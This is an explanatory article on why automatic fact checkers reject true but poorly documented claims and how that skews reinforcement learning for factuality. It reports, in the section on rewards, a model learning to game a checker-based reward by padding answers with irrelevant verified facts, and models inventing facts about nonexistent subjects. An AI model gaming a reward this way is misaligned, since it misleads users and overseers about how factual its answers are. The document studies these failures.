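# True claims that automatic fact checkers reject for lack of evidence, and what this does to reinforcement learning for factuality

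## How does an automatic checker come to reject a true claim?

An automatic claim checker, or verifier, is a program that splits a text into separate factual statements, looks up evidence for each one and gives each a verdict. Researchers built the current checkers to measure how often large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get facts wrong. People can do this by hand, but slowly. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelancers to check short model-written biographies against Wikipedia. The biographies averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the model, and each biography cost about four dollars to check. A program costs far less, which is one reason developers now also use checkers to provide rewards when they train a model.

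A checker can confirm a claim only if it finds evidence for it. Some true claims appear nowhere in the text it searches, and others appear there but the search misses them. The checker usually labels these claims "not supported". A verdict of "not supported" or "refuted" on a true claim is a false-refute verdict.

### From an answer to a score

Most checkers follow the same three steps, which *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sums up as decompose, search and verify. FActScore, the system from the biography study, is an early and simple version of this method.

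First a language model splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information and that a reader could check alone. A whole sentence is too coarse a unit: ChatGPT's sentences in the biography study held 4.4 facts on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. For each claim, a retriever then looks for relevant text in a knowledge source, the body of text that the checker may consult. FActScore's knowledge source is a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 April 2023, cut into passages of up to 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The retriever picks five passages, and it takes them only from the article about the person in question. A second language model, the judge, receives those passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?", and its reply becomes the verdict. The last step averages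 the verdicts:

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbf{1}[\,C\ \text{supports}\ a\,]$$

Here *y* is the answer, *A_y* is the list of its atomic claims, and *C* is the knowledge source. The bracket equals 1 if *C* supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the mean of *f* over the prompts it answers, so it excludes refusals.

The formula measures whether *C* supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues chose this definition deliberately because sources sometimes conflict, and they preferred to ask whether a source that users trust backs a claim. Under that definition, the score is correct when it counts a true claim that Wikipedia omits as "not supported". The error comes from reading ChatGPT's score of 58% as "58% of its claims are true", or from training a model as if the number meant that.

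### Two labels or three

FActScore has two labels, and it uses "not supported" both when the source contradicts the claim and when the source contains nothing on the matter. Other checkers distinguish these cases with a third verdict, usually "not enough information" or "insufficient evidence". FEVER, a widely used set of test claims derived from Wikipedia, has the labels supported, refuted and not enough information. AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web, adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence.

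VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a checker built for many kinds of text, shows how the third label can disappear. It extracts only claims that evidence could in principle settle, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction. It then searches Google for each claim and collects up to ten results. The judge sees only the title, link and snippet of each result, not the full page. A response's score combines precision, the share of its claims that the judge finds supported, with recall, which reaches its maximum once the response has *K* supported claims. *K* is the median number of claims that the tested models produce on that type of task (26 for biographies). Rejecting a true claim can therefore lower both precision and recall, because the claim counts as unsupported and does not count toward *K*.

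VeriScore defines three outcomes for a claim: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims this way using search results. The annotators marked 176 as supported (55%), 135 as inconclusive (42.2%) and only 9 as contradicted (2.8%). Because contradictions were so rare, the team merged them with the inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" class. About 94% of these unsupported claims had been labeled inconclusive. The team acknowledges that this system makes it hard to decide whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination, meaning something the model made up.

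A third label, "not enough information", also helps only if the judge uses it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) ran a checker built on a 9-billion-parameter open model over claims from FEVER and its adversarially written sequel, FEVER 2.0, with all of Wikipedia as the source. Of the 65 claims whose correct label was "not enough information", the checker labeled 14 correctly, called 48 "supported" or "refuted", and gave no usable verdict on 3. When Wikipedia had pages on the general subject, the judge tended to draw a verdict from them.

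### Following one claim through

In this invented example, somebody asks a chatbot about Ana Brezovar, a Slovenian engineer of the 1950s with a four-sentence article on English Wikipedia. The answer contains five atomic claims: she was an engineer, she was Slovenian, she was born in 1911, she studied in Ljubljana, and she designed the footbridge at Podlesk. All five are true, but the article covers only the first four. The fifth appears in a 1952 regional newspaper that a library has scanned and put online.

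A checker like FActScore retrieves its passages from the Wikipedia article. None of them mentions a footbridge, so the judge labels the claim "False", and the answer scores 4/5 = 0.8 although everything in it is correct. The verdict and the score would have been the same if the model had named a made-up opera house instead of the footbridge. If it had left out the footbridge claim, the score would have been 1.

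A checker of the VeriScore type has a better chance of finding the newspaper, because the newspaper is on the web. It sends the claim to Google in English. The search returns the Wikipedia article, some pages about other Brezovars, and a tourist page on Podlesk whose snippet breaks off just before the sentence about the bridge's designer. The scanned newspaper, which is in Slovene, is not in the top ten results. The evidence is inconclusive, and the checker has only two labels, so it outputs "unsupported".

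If the snippet had been slightly longer and included the words "built to Brezovar's plans", a strict judge might still not rate the claim as supported, because those words do not prove that she designed the whole bridge.

A true claim can fail because the source lacks the fact, because the retriever misses the passage, or because the judge misreads the passage it receives. The checker's *coverage* of a given kind of claim is the probability that the source contains a true claim of that kind and the retriever can find it. A missing fact and a missed passage are both coverage gaps, and the judge cannot tell them apart because it receives nothing relevant in either case. A better judge could correct misreadings, but even a perfect judge would have rejected the footbridge claim on the evidence of the four-sentence article.

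### How often each thing goes wrong

In a small audit of rejected claims about little-known people, Min and colleagues found a true claim that the campaigner Hibo Wardere had published a memoir. Wikipedia, the source used for checking, did not mention the memoir, but Google Books did. Another claim in their data placed Zamfir Arbore on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. This fact is on the newspaper's Wikipedia page but not on Arbore's own. The human annotators missed it, and a retriever restricted to the subject's own article would miss it too.

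Web search snippets can also omit the evidence for a true claim. Song and colleagues took 15 claims that their annotators had called inconclusive and opened the full pages behind the snippets. Two claims were too vague to check. One, about the programming framework Angular, turned out to be true. The supporting fact, that Google maintains Angular, was in a notice at the bottom of the page but not in the snippets. The researchers searched further for the other 12 and found weak evidence against one and nothing decisive on the rest. Reading full pages confirmed only one of the 15 claims, which suggests that longer snippets alone would not fix the problem, though the sample is tiny.

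Pavlíček and colleagues give the most careful account of where evidence is lost, because they tracked the evidence that human annotators had used. With the full Wikipedia as the source, complete evidence existed for all 128 FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims that called for a definite verdict, as expected for claims derived from Wikipedia. The standard search delivered that evidence to the judge for 109 of the claims and lost it for 19. Only 39 of 99 real-world claims from AVeriTeC had every page the annotators cited in the archived web collections, and the judge received passages from all the cited pages for only six. Other pages may have served equally well, so these figures probably overstate the loss. They still show that a checker that searches Wikipedia looks much better on a benchmark written from Wikipedia than it would on real-world claims.

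In the same study, the team repeated the test with tiny collections built from the annotators' own evidence, so that the evidence was easy to find. The checker still returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that deserved a definite verdict, although the judge had complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the judge itself did not give a definite verdict. In the other 18, automatic validation rules overrode the judge's definite verdict. Two of these 18 claims needed two passages together for support. The judge marked each passage as partial support, but the rule required a single passage that was sufficient alone. Most of the 34 claims were false and the checker should have refuted them, so the count is not limited to rejected true claims.

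Other error counts fall in between, and they differ widely. In *FActScore*, Min and colleagues sorted 30 wrong verdicts, in either direction, from a ChatGPT-based checker. They traced 70% to retrieved passages with no direct evidence, 17% to passages that distracted the judge, and 3% to a misjudgement despite the right passage. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking the claims in peer reviews, found more errors in judging than in retrieval. On the part of the benchmark with known answers, 55.3% of errors came from a judge that had the right passage but rejected the claim over a missing detail, such as an exact count, and 36.0% came from passages that the retriever never found. Retrieval has less to miss there because a reviewer's claim concerns one paper that the checker already has. *FActScore*'s setting is closer to checking an obscure biography, and most of its errors came from retrieval.

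Judges also sometimes mark claims "supported" when the evidence doesn't support them. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which describes a faster relative of VeriScore, reports that about 8.5% of its verdicts were wrong and that 76% of the wrong ones were false "supported" verdicts. The evaluation compared each verdict with the evidence the checker had retrieved, so if the checker found no evidence for a true claim and the judge marked it "unsupported", the verdict counted as correct. A checker can therefore have a low error rate by this measure and still miss the evidence for many true claims.

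### When the score becomes a reward

As long as a checker only measures, its gaps distort a number in a table. In training they can change the model. Reinforcement learning works by trial and score: the model, which the field calls the policy, writes answers to a prompt, a reward function turns each answer into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the standard objective:

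$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

The policy π_θ answers prompt *x* with *y* and receives the reward *r*. The second term penalises the policy for drifting too far from a reference model π_ref, and β sets the strength of that penalty. When training uses a checker, *r* is a function of the checker's verdicts. A support-based reward rises with the share or number of supported claims. Some designs instead penalise only answers that the retrieved evidence contradicts.

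This objective does not distinguish correct verdicts from mistaken ones. If a checker erred at random, its errors would largely cancel over many thousands of scored answers. Errors from a coverage gap do not cancel, because they affect the same kinds of claim every time, and the model learns from them as it would from any other pattern in the rewards.

Models do find such regularities. In the Meta study *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) sped up VeriScore from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds so that it could score answers during training. Rewarding factual precision alone produced shorter and less detailed answers, since it is easier to get one safe fact right than fifty. When the reward also credited detail, the model padded its answers. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version said that he was an immigration attorney and that details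 of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The checker gave this answer a high score. The team then added a third component to the reward, in which a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model for quality and relevance.

Chen and colleagues report that this reward lowered hallucination rates by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks. They measured this with the original VeriScore, which also depends on Google snippets. A model that had only learned to avoid true but hard-to-find claims would also score better on VeriScore, so the result cannot rule out that explanation.

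An independent attempt at reproduction was less encouraging. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained five factuality methods, including Meta's, and found that 36% of the biographies from their version of the Meta model contained claims that were supported but irrelevant to the prompt. They ran only a tenth of the published number of training steps, so this is weak evidence about the original model. Their more general finding, which bears directly on coverage, is that the choice of evidence source affected the scores more than any of the five training methods did.

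The Wildes answer is suggestive because it replaces a man about whom little is documented with a well-documented subject. But no one reports that the checker had rejected true claims about him, and the model may simply have known little. No study seems to isolate directly whether reinforcement learning that uses checkers' verdicts as its reward steers models away from rare but correct knowledge and toward well-documented facts. There are measurements of the separate steps, starting with how checkers treat a claim their source doesn't cover, and arguments about how those steps combine.

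## When does a source's silence count against a claim?

A source's silence counts against a claim when the source is meant to be complete. A railway timetable is meant to list every train, so the lack of a 14:05 is good evidence that no train leaves then. Almost nobody keeps a complete address book, so a missing entry is no evidence that a person doesn't exist. Database researchers call the first reading the closed-world assumption, under which anything the records leave out is false. The second is the open-world assumption, under which anything they leave out is unknown.

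A checker with only two labels groups claims that its source doesn't record with false ones. Anyone who reads its score as the share of true claims, or trains a model on it, is in effect making the closed-world assumption that whatever the source omits is false. An encyclopedia fits neither this assumption nor the open-world assumption that an omission is no evidence either way, because it is nearly complete for the birthplaces of prime ministers and very incomplete for the charitable donations of actors. How much a gap counts against a claim therefore depends on how complete the source is for that kind of fact.

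### What a missing confirmation is worth

Let *p* be the probability, before anybody checks, that a claim is true. For a language model's claims, this is the model's accuracy on claims of that kind. Let *c* be the coverage, the probability that a true claim of that kind is in the source and the retriever finds it. Assume the source contains no falsehoods and the judge makes no mistakes.

A claim can then fail to find support in two ways. It may be true but missed, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *c*). Or it may be false, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, and a source without falsehoods never supports a false claim. The probability that an unsupported claim is true is the first case as a share of both:

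$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{no support})=\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose 1,000 claims about famous people have an accuracy of 0.8 and a coverage of 0.95 (all values here are illustrative). Of the 800 true claims, the checker confirms 760 and misses 40. It also finds no support for the 200 false claims, so 40 of the 240 rejected claims (about 0.17) are true. If coverage falls to 0.3 and accuracy stays the same, the checker misses 560 of the 800 true claims, and 560 of the 760 rejected claims (about 0.74) are true.

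The second calculation assumes too high an accuracy, because models also make more mistakes about obscure subjects. In the biography study, ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure. If accuracy is 0.4 and coverage is 0.3, then out of 1,000 claims the checker finds no support for 280 of the 400 true ones or for any of the 600 false ones. It rejects 880 claims, and 280 of them, about 0.32, are true.

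The checker is right about 68% of the claims it rejects about obscure people, but mostly because the model is so often wrong about them. Rejecting every claim about them without opening a single page would be right 60% of the time. A missing confirmation multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1 − *c*, where *c* is the coverage. For the famous subjects, with a coverage of 0.95, this divides the odds by twenty and lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.17. For the obscure ones, with a coverage of 0.3, it multiplies the odds by 0.7 and lowers the probability only from 0.4 to 0.32.

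The formula also implies that a rejected claim is more likely false than true only if *c* is greater than 2 − 1/*p*. With an accuracy of 0.8, coverage has to be above 0.75, and with an accuracy of 0.9, it has to be above 0.89. With an accuracy of 0.5 or less, any coverage above zero is enough. So the more accurate a model becomes, the more complete the source has to be for most of the checker's rejections to be right.

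Under the same assumptions, the checker supports a share *pc* of the claims, so a score alone isn't enough to work out *p* or *c*. ChatGPT's 16% for the rarest people would mean an accuracy of about 0.18 if Wikipedia's coverage of them were 0.9, and about 0.53 if it were 0.3. PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine, also lost about half its score between the most and the least frequently mentioned people. Its search may have found less about the obscure ones, or it may have found facts that Wikipedia omits. Separating the two explanations requires checking the rejected claims against other sources.

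### Facts that a page "should" contain

The annotators for FActScore counted Wikipedia's silence against some claims. Min and colleagues drew 30 random claims by PerplexityAI that the annotators had marked "not supported" and sorted them by the reason for the label. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia conflicted with the claim. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the baseball player Eric Hacker was the league's Pitcher of the Year, but according to Wikipedia he was Pitcher of the Week.

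Another seven claims (23.3%) fell into the category "page-level contradiction". A reader notices these errors only after reading the whole page, often because the page lacks a fact that it should contain if the fact were true. In those cases no sentence on the page contradicts the claim, and the annotator has applied the closed-world assumption to that one page.

The study gives two examples. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye, but her page does not mention the film and the film's page does not mention her. It also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to various charities, but his page does not mention donations.

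These two gaps should be weighted very differently. An actress's page usually lists her notable films, and the film's own page may also list the credit, so a true credit would probably appear on at least one of them. Encyclopedias rarely record which charities an actor has given to, so the silence on Kang Ji-hwan's page barely changes the probability of the claim.

Even the film credit is not settled. Faye worked for decades with Cecil B. DeMille, who directed *Cleopatra*, so a small part in it would not be surprising, and Wikipedia cast lists often leave out small parts. But PerplexityAI called *Cleopatra* one of her *notable* films, and a page is less likely to omit those. The study's comment on the case cites only the two Wikipedia pages that don't mention the credit, and no cast record. This shows that Wikipedia doesn't confirm the credit, but not whether Faye appeared in the film.

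Three more of the 30 rejections were annotator errors, typically because the subject's own page didn't mention the fact. If all ten of these rejections were made because one page didn't mention the fact, that reasoning was wrong in three of them, even before anyone looked outside Wikipedia. Ten cases are far too few to estimate a rate.

### When contradictions get their own label

The formula above treats contradicted and unmentioned claims alike, as FActScore does. A checker with a third label, "insufficient evidence", takes the contradicted claims out, and what remains is silence in the strict sense. Let *d* be the probability that the source contradicts a false claim and the retriever finds the contradiction. Silence now follows a true claim with probability 1 − *c* and a false one with probability 1 − *d*:

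$$P(\text{true}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1-d)}$$

If *d* is 0.8 for the 1,000 claims about famous people, the source is still silent on 40 true claims, but it now contradicts 160 of the 200 false ones and is silent on only 40. A claim labeled "insufficient evidence" then has a 0.5 probability of being true, compared with 0.17 in the two-label calculation. If *d* equals *c*, the two factors cancel and silence doesn't change the probability that a claim is true.

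Silence counts against a claim only to the extent that the source confirms true claims more often than it contradicts false ones, which depends on the kind of fact. An article that gives a person's birth year confirms the right year and contradicts every wrong one, so an article that gives no year is no evidence against any particular year. But articles don't list the films an actor did not make, so they rarely contradict a false film credit, and *d* is close to zero. If an article's list of credits is nearly complete, a film's absence from it is strong evidence that the actor was not in that film.

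Web evidence seems to contradict few claims, as the VeriScore annotations showed, so nearly every claim that isn't supported would be labeled neither supported nor contradicted. A designer of a training reward then has to decide whether to penalize the model when sources are silent on a claim, which contradiction-based rewards do not do.

### Do checkers notice that the evidence is silent?

Researchers were testing whether fact checkers can detect insufficient evidence before people began using them as rewards. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), Atanasova and colleagues removed information from sufficient evidence and tested whether models detected the gap. According to Pavlíček and colleagues' summary, this depended on what was missing.

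More recent work suggests that many checkers learn to detect something simpler than insufficient evidence. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) examined how benchmark builders make their "not enough information" items. Builders can leave the evidence field empty, fill it with a standard placeholder, insert a passage on an unrelated topic, or pick a passage that is on the right topic but doesn't decide the claim. Items made in any of these ways get the same label.

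The team built such variants from SciFact, a set of expert-written scientific claims paired with research abstracts. Each test variant had 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 undecidable claims, and only the evidence for the undecidable ones changed. The team trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on one variant and tested it on the others, measuring its F1 score for the "not enough information" label. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of undecidable claims the model finds with how often it is right when it uses the label.

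A model trained on placeholders scored 1.000 when the test also used placeholders, because it had learned to recognise an empty field. On related but insufficient passages it scored 0.000, because it never chose the label for insufficient evidence. Three different models, each trained five times, gave the same result.

A passage automatically chosen as insufficient may actually settle the claim, so two annotators checked 250 candidates and rejected 10.8%. The placeholder-trained model recognised none of the 54 confirmed hard cases held out for testing. A model trained on unrelated passages recognised 21.6% and labelled 57.4% "supported". Training on passages that shared many words with the claim raised recognition to about 69%, and training on a balanced mixture of all the variants raised it to 91.5%.

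The larger models behind chatbots do better at first, but fine-tuning can undo this. Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, recognised 96.3% of the hard cases without any special training. This was partly because it overused the label, giving it to 45.3% of the test claims when 34.5% should have had it. After fine-tuning on placeholder items alone, it recognised 1.1%. Anyone who fine-tunes a small judge to save time or money could damage it this way without seeing a drop on a matching test.

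The study is limited because its main results concern scientific claims, it includes only 54 hard cases, and the team fine-tuned only one chat model. But the hard cases resemble what a checker finds when it looks up an obscure person. The retriever usually returns passages about the right person that don't contain the fact being checked, like the four-sentence article on Ana Brezovar, the invented engineer in the previous section.

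Pavlíček and colleagues found a similar split with a different method. They gave the checker only a small collection of passages and tested it on the 65 undecidable claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0. The collection had nothing on the subject of 39 claims, and the checker got 38 of them right. For the other 26, the collection had passages about a related claim, and the checker got only 11 right. When it could search all of Wikipedia, its total fell from 49 correct to the 14 reported in the previous section.

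The team repeated the full-Wikipedia test on claims it had not used before. The checker was right on 67 of 238 undecidable claims, about 28%. An agent that chose its own searches was right on 90, about 38%, but it gave the judge complete evidence for fewer of the decidable claims.

Some of these errors may be mistakes in the benchmark, because the annotators may have missed a page that settles a claim. The team did not check whether what the judge read supported its extra verdicts. The figures therefore measure disagreement with the labels, and the judge may have been right in an unknown share of those cases.

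Judges also make the opposite mistake and answer "not enough information" when the reference answer is definite. The same study gave ten judge models identical evidence for 215 claims that annotators had marked supported or refuted. Depending on the model, 17 to 82 of these claims were judged "not enough information", and larger models were no less likely to do this. The team had not confirmed that the evidence for every claim was complete, so some of these answers may have been reasonable.

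In a few of the cases with complete evidence, the verdict depends on the closed-world assumption. One FEVER claim calls *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a horror film. The evidence describes it as science fiction, so the annotators marked the claim refuted, while the judge answered that the evidence was insufficient. The annotators had treated the stated genre as the only one, though many films are both. Another claim concerns a music genre called benzodiazepine. The evidence defines benzodiazepines as a class of drugs, but the judge did not take this as proof that no such genre exists. The judge seems too cautious about the drug, but its answer about the film is reasonable. A language model proposed the grouping of these cases and nobody validated it independently, but the individual examples show that some "refuted" labels already rely on an argument from silence. A judge trained to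 reproduce the labels would learn to argue from silence too.

### Silence about real-world claims

FEVER's claims come from Wikipedia, so an annotator can at least say what a complete search would cover. AVeriTeC was an attempt to do the same for claims that people made in public. According to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024), its claims come from 50 fact-checking organisations. One annotator writes questions about a claim, answers them from the web and the fact-checkers' article, and chooses a verdict. A second annotator chooses a verdict from those questions and answers alone. If the verdicts differ, a new pair repeats the process, and if that pair also disagrees, the claim is dropped.

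This procedure tests whether the evidence is enough for another person to reach the same verdict, which is stricter than asking whether a page on the subject exists. It also means that two people agreed on each "not enough evidence" label after a search, though better evidence than the annotators found may exist elsewhere.

The organisers also supply a collection of web pages for each claim, so that teams need not pay for a search engine. A source in these collections can be silent for purely technical reasons, such as a page failing to load, and this lowers *c* just as a missing fact does. One team in the 2024 competition found that for 297 of 500 development claims, the software that extracts text from web pages had failed on at least one page that the annotators had used. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports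 that claims in the 2025 collections had an average of 1,019 web addresses each, of which 593 yielded usable text.

The collections can also give away the answer. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022), Glockner and colleagues argued that a fair test needs evidence that is sufficient and does not leak an existing fact-check. Pavlíček and colleagues report that Glockner's team found such leaks for most of the false claims in one dataset built from web evidence. AVeriTeC's rules restrict evidence to pages that were online before the claim, but the 2024 organisers still found human-written fact-checks of some test claims in their collections and issued a cleaned version. A leaked fact-check may state that a claim lacks evidence, so a system can copy that verdict without judging whether a source's silence counts against the claim.

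The competition counts a verdict only if the system also retrieved adequate evidence. The best system scored 63% in 2024 and 33.17% in 2025, but these figures are not comparable. In 2024 a formula compared the wording of a system's evidence with the annotators', which penalised systems that reached the right verdict using different evidence. In 2025 a language model compared the content instead. The 2025 rules also limited teams to openly available models that ran on a single graphics processor and took at most a minute per claim on average.

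Pavlíček and colleagues note that no system in the 2025 competition scored above 0.1 on the classes for insufficient and for conflicting evidence. These very low scores have more than one possible cause. If the scoring also required adequate evidence, some systems may have chosen the right label but lost the point because of the evidence they retrieved. The limit on model size also excluded the strongest models of the time, but it allowed the kind of checker that a training run is likely to use, since rewards have to be computed quickly.

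The test set gave the teams little reason to work on the problem. Of its 1,000 claims, 71.9% were refuted, 4.2% had too little evidence and 1.7% had conflicting evidence, so a system that never used the last two labels could still get 94.1% of the verdicts right. Fact-checkers mostly publish on claims they can settle, usually false ones that have spread widely. When a checker scores a chatbot's answer about a little-known engineer, the source lacks evidence for or against a claim much more often.

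## How many of the rejected claims about obscure subjects are true?

The direct way to answer this is to search other sources for claims that annotators or a checker have rejected. Researchers have seldom done this, and the best-known attempt covered 30 claims. Larger studies count how often a source contains nothing about a claim, which is easier to measure but doesn't show whether the claim is true.

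### Thirty rejections checked against the web

Min and colleagues suspected that Wikipedia might have too little information about obscure people, which would make a model lose marks for true statements. They had classed people by how often they are mentioned in Wikipedia or how many views their page gets, whichever was larger. A value below 100 counted as "very rare", and one from 100 to 1,000 as "rare". They randomly sampled 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about people in these groups and searched the whole web for each. They found support for three, including the claim about Hibo Wardere's memoir.

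Three out of 30 is 10%, but the audit's sample is too small to estimate precisely what share of rejected claims are true. A 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 3.5% to 26%.

The search could also miss true claims. A fact recorded only in a printed local history can't be found online, so some of the other 27 claims may be true as well. The sample left out the most obscure people because it included only people with a Wikipedia page. Human annotators made the rejections, and they could open any page in English Wikipedia. FActScore's automatic version checks each claim against only a few passages and would probably reject more true claims than the annotators did.

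Min and colleagues found the audit reassuring because Wikipedia contained most of the important information they could find anywhere on the web. That seems fair when the goal is to evaluate ChatGPT. If a tenth of the rejected claims about the rarest people are true, ChatGPT's score for them rises from 16% to about 24%, so most of its claims about them are still false. The audit looks less reassuring when the goal is to train a model.

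### Two rates from one audit

The 10% is the share of rejected claims that are true. The share of true claims that the checker rejects can be much larger. The counts below are invented and assume that every supported claim is true.

| | Famous people | Obscure people |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Supported | 800 | 200 |
| Rejected | 200 | 800 |
| Rejected but true | 20 | 80 |
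| All true claims | 820 | 280 |
| **Share of rejections that are true** | 10% | 10% |
| **Share of true claims that get rejected** | 2.4% | 28.6% |

In both columns, a tenth of the rejected claims are true. But the model wrote so few true claims about obscure people that the 80 wrongly rejected ones make up more than a quarter of them.

ChatGPT's real numbers give a similar result. Wikipedia supported 16 of every 100 claims about the rarest people. If 10% of the other 84 were true, the annotators rejected 8.4 of 24.4 true claims, or 34%. Using the ends of the interval instead of 10% gives a range of about 16% to 57%. These estimates are rough because the audit pooled "rare" and "very rare" people, while the 16% covers only the rarest group. If Wikipedia supported 30% of claims across both groups, the estimate would drop from 34% to 19%.

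Someone reading a single fact-check needs the share of rejected claims that are true to know how far to trust a "not supported" verdict. For reinforcement learning, the share of true claims that are rejected matters more, because it is the chance that a model gets no credit for a correct claim. If the judge makes no mistakes, this share is one minus the coverage.

### A million articles written from memory

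Picking test subjects from Wikipedia guarantees that Wikipedia covers them. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, avoided this by letting the models choose the subjects. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write an encyclopedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush and mark the names in it that deserved their own articles. The model then wrote those articles, marked more names, and continued until it had produced about a million articles. It had no search engine, so it wrote everything from memory.

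The team drew 1,000 of the articles at random. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten atomic claims from each and compared them with the full Wikipedia article on the subject. Wikipedia had an article for only 567 of the 1,000 subjects. For those subjects, the Wikipedia articles supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and contained insufficient evidence to judge the remaining 30.5%.

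The refuted share is so low partly because the judge is told not to call a claim refuted just because Wikipedia doesn't mention it. Suppose an article states that a school opened in 1920. If Wikipedia gives 1850, the verdict is "refuted". If Wikipedia mentions only that the school is in Paris and offers art programs, the verdict is "insufficient". Saeed and Razniewski put this example in the instructions, but the judge still sometimes made the mistake. So they also had a program search its explanations of "refuted" verdicts for phrases like "does not mention", and the program changed 2.3% of those verdicts to "insufficient".

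A two-label checker reading the same evidence would have reported the same 68.4% support rate and rejected all the other claims. The evidence would have contradicted only about 4% of those. If the checker also had to score the 433 subjects with no Wikipedia page, it would reject every claim about them, and the support rate over all 1,000 articles would fall to about 39% with no change in the model.

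Human validation of these figures is limited. One annotator reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts on Wikipedia evidence, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 87.9% of the "supported" verdicts, 81.8% of the "refuted" ones and 93.9% of the "insufficient" ones. Saeed and Razniewski argue that the disagreements mostly cancel out, because the annotator's totals (37 supported, 24 refuted, 38 insufficient) were close to the judge's.

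The 68.4% support rate could easily be several points too high. Errors in the verdicts cancel out when each verdict is equally common, but in the real sample "supported" is by far the most common. If 12% of the "supported" verdicts are wrong, the rate falls by about 8 points, and correcting errors in the other two classes could add back only about 2. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent, since the annotator is said to agree with 81.8% of 33 "refuted" verdicts, which is 27 claims, but to have used that label only 24 times in total.

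### What the unverifiable claims might be

Wikipedia supported 84.6% of the claims in articles two links from the starting subject, Vannevar Bush, and 56.0% in articles six links away. The refuted share stayed at about 1%, while the unverifiable share tripled from 14.4% to 43.0%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model makes no more false claims about remote subjects, and that the evaluation can't verify the model's knowledge of them.

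The refuted share may be low because the model is right or because Wikipedia has little to contradict it with, so a low share doesn't show that the unverifiable claims are mostly true. Suppose Wikipedia contradicts half of all false claims. Then a refuted share of 1.2% means that about 2.4% of the claims are false, and nearly all of the unverifiable ones are true. If Wikipedia contradicts only one false claim in 25, the same 1.2% means that 30% of the claims are false, including nearly all of the unverifiable ones.

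Earlier studies don't settle how many of the rejected claims are true. Contradictions were common among the rejected PerplexityAI claims but rare among VeriScore's. Neither set came from articles a model wrote about subjects it chose.

The team's reported "precision", 97.1% for this sample, has the same problem. It is the number of supported claims divided by the number of supported and refuted claims combined, so it estimates the model's accuracy only if the source is as likely to contradict a false claim as to confirm a true one. That seems unlikely for obscure subjects with short articles.

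Obscurity doesn't fully explain unverifiable claims either. The team also had GPT-5-mini write on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects, which should be among the best covered. The judge still found insufficient evidence for 13.3% of the resulting claims.

### Subjects without a Wikipedia page

For subjects that Wikipedia lacks, Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 websites that they had rated for quality, including other encyclopedias, government sites, academic publishers and news agencies. They blocked Wikipedia and its copies and used up to three pages per subject. Of the 433 subjects, 311 had usable evidence. That evidence supported 57.6% of the claims, refuted 0.6%, and neither supported nor refuted the other 41.8%.

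These numbers give a rough lower bound on the error of a checker that has only Wikipedia. If each of the 1,000 articles counts as one claim, Wikipedia supports 388, and the checker would reject the other 612. The curated websites confirm about 179 of those. So if the judge's "supported" verdicts are right, at least 29% of the claims the checker rejects would be true, and it would reject at least 32% of all the true claims. Both figures are lower bounds because the calculation counts as false every claim that neither source confirms.

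The 29% is almost three times the rate in the biography audit. The main reason is probably that everybody in that audit had a Wikipedia page, though the models also differ. The curated sites may have missed many true claims, since they had usable pages for only 779 of the 1,000 subjects in the whole sample and supported 56.5% of the claims.

The estimate counts every claim about the remaining 122 subjects as false because nobody could find usable evidence on them. Some of these subjects are probably real but barely documented, and others may not exist. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper with a larger audit of the same encyclopedia (20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects), warns that following links from article to article can lead to subjects the model made up.

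Models invent facts about things that don't exist. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked three models to list what they knew about 100 made-up subjects, such as the Valdora Strait and the National Archive of Future Events. The right response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 made 213 claims about 22 of the subjects, Llama 4 Scout made 617 about 91, and DeepSeek V3.2 made 1,944 about 43. If missing evidence never counted as refutation, nearly all of these inventions would go unpunished.

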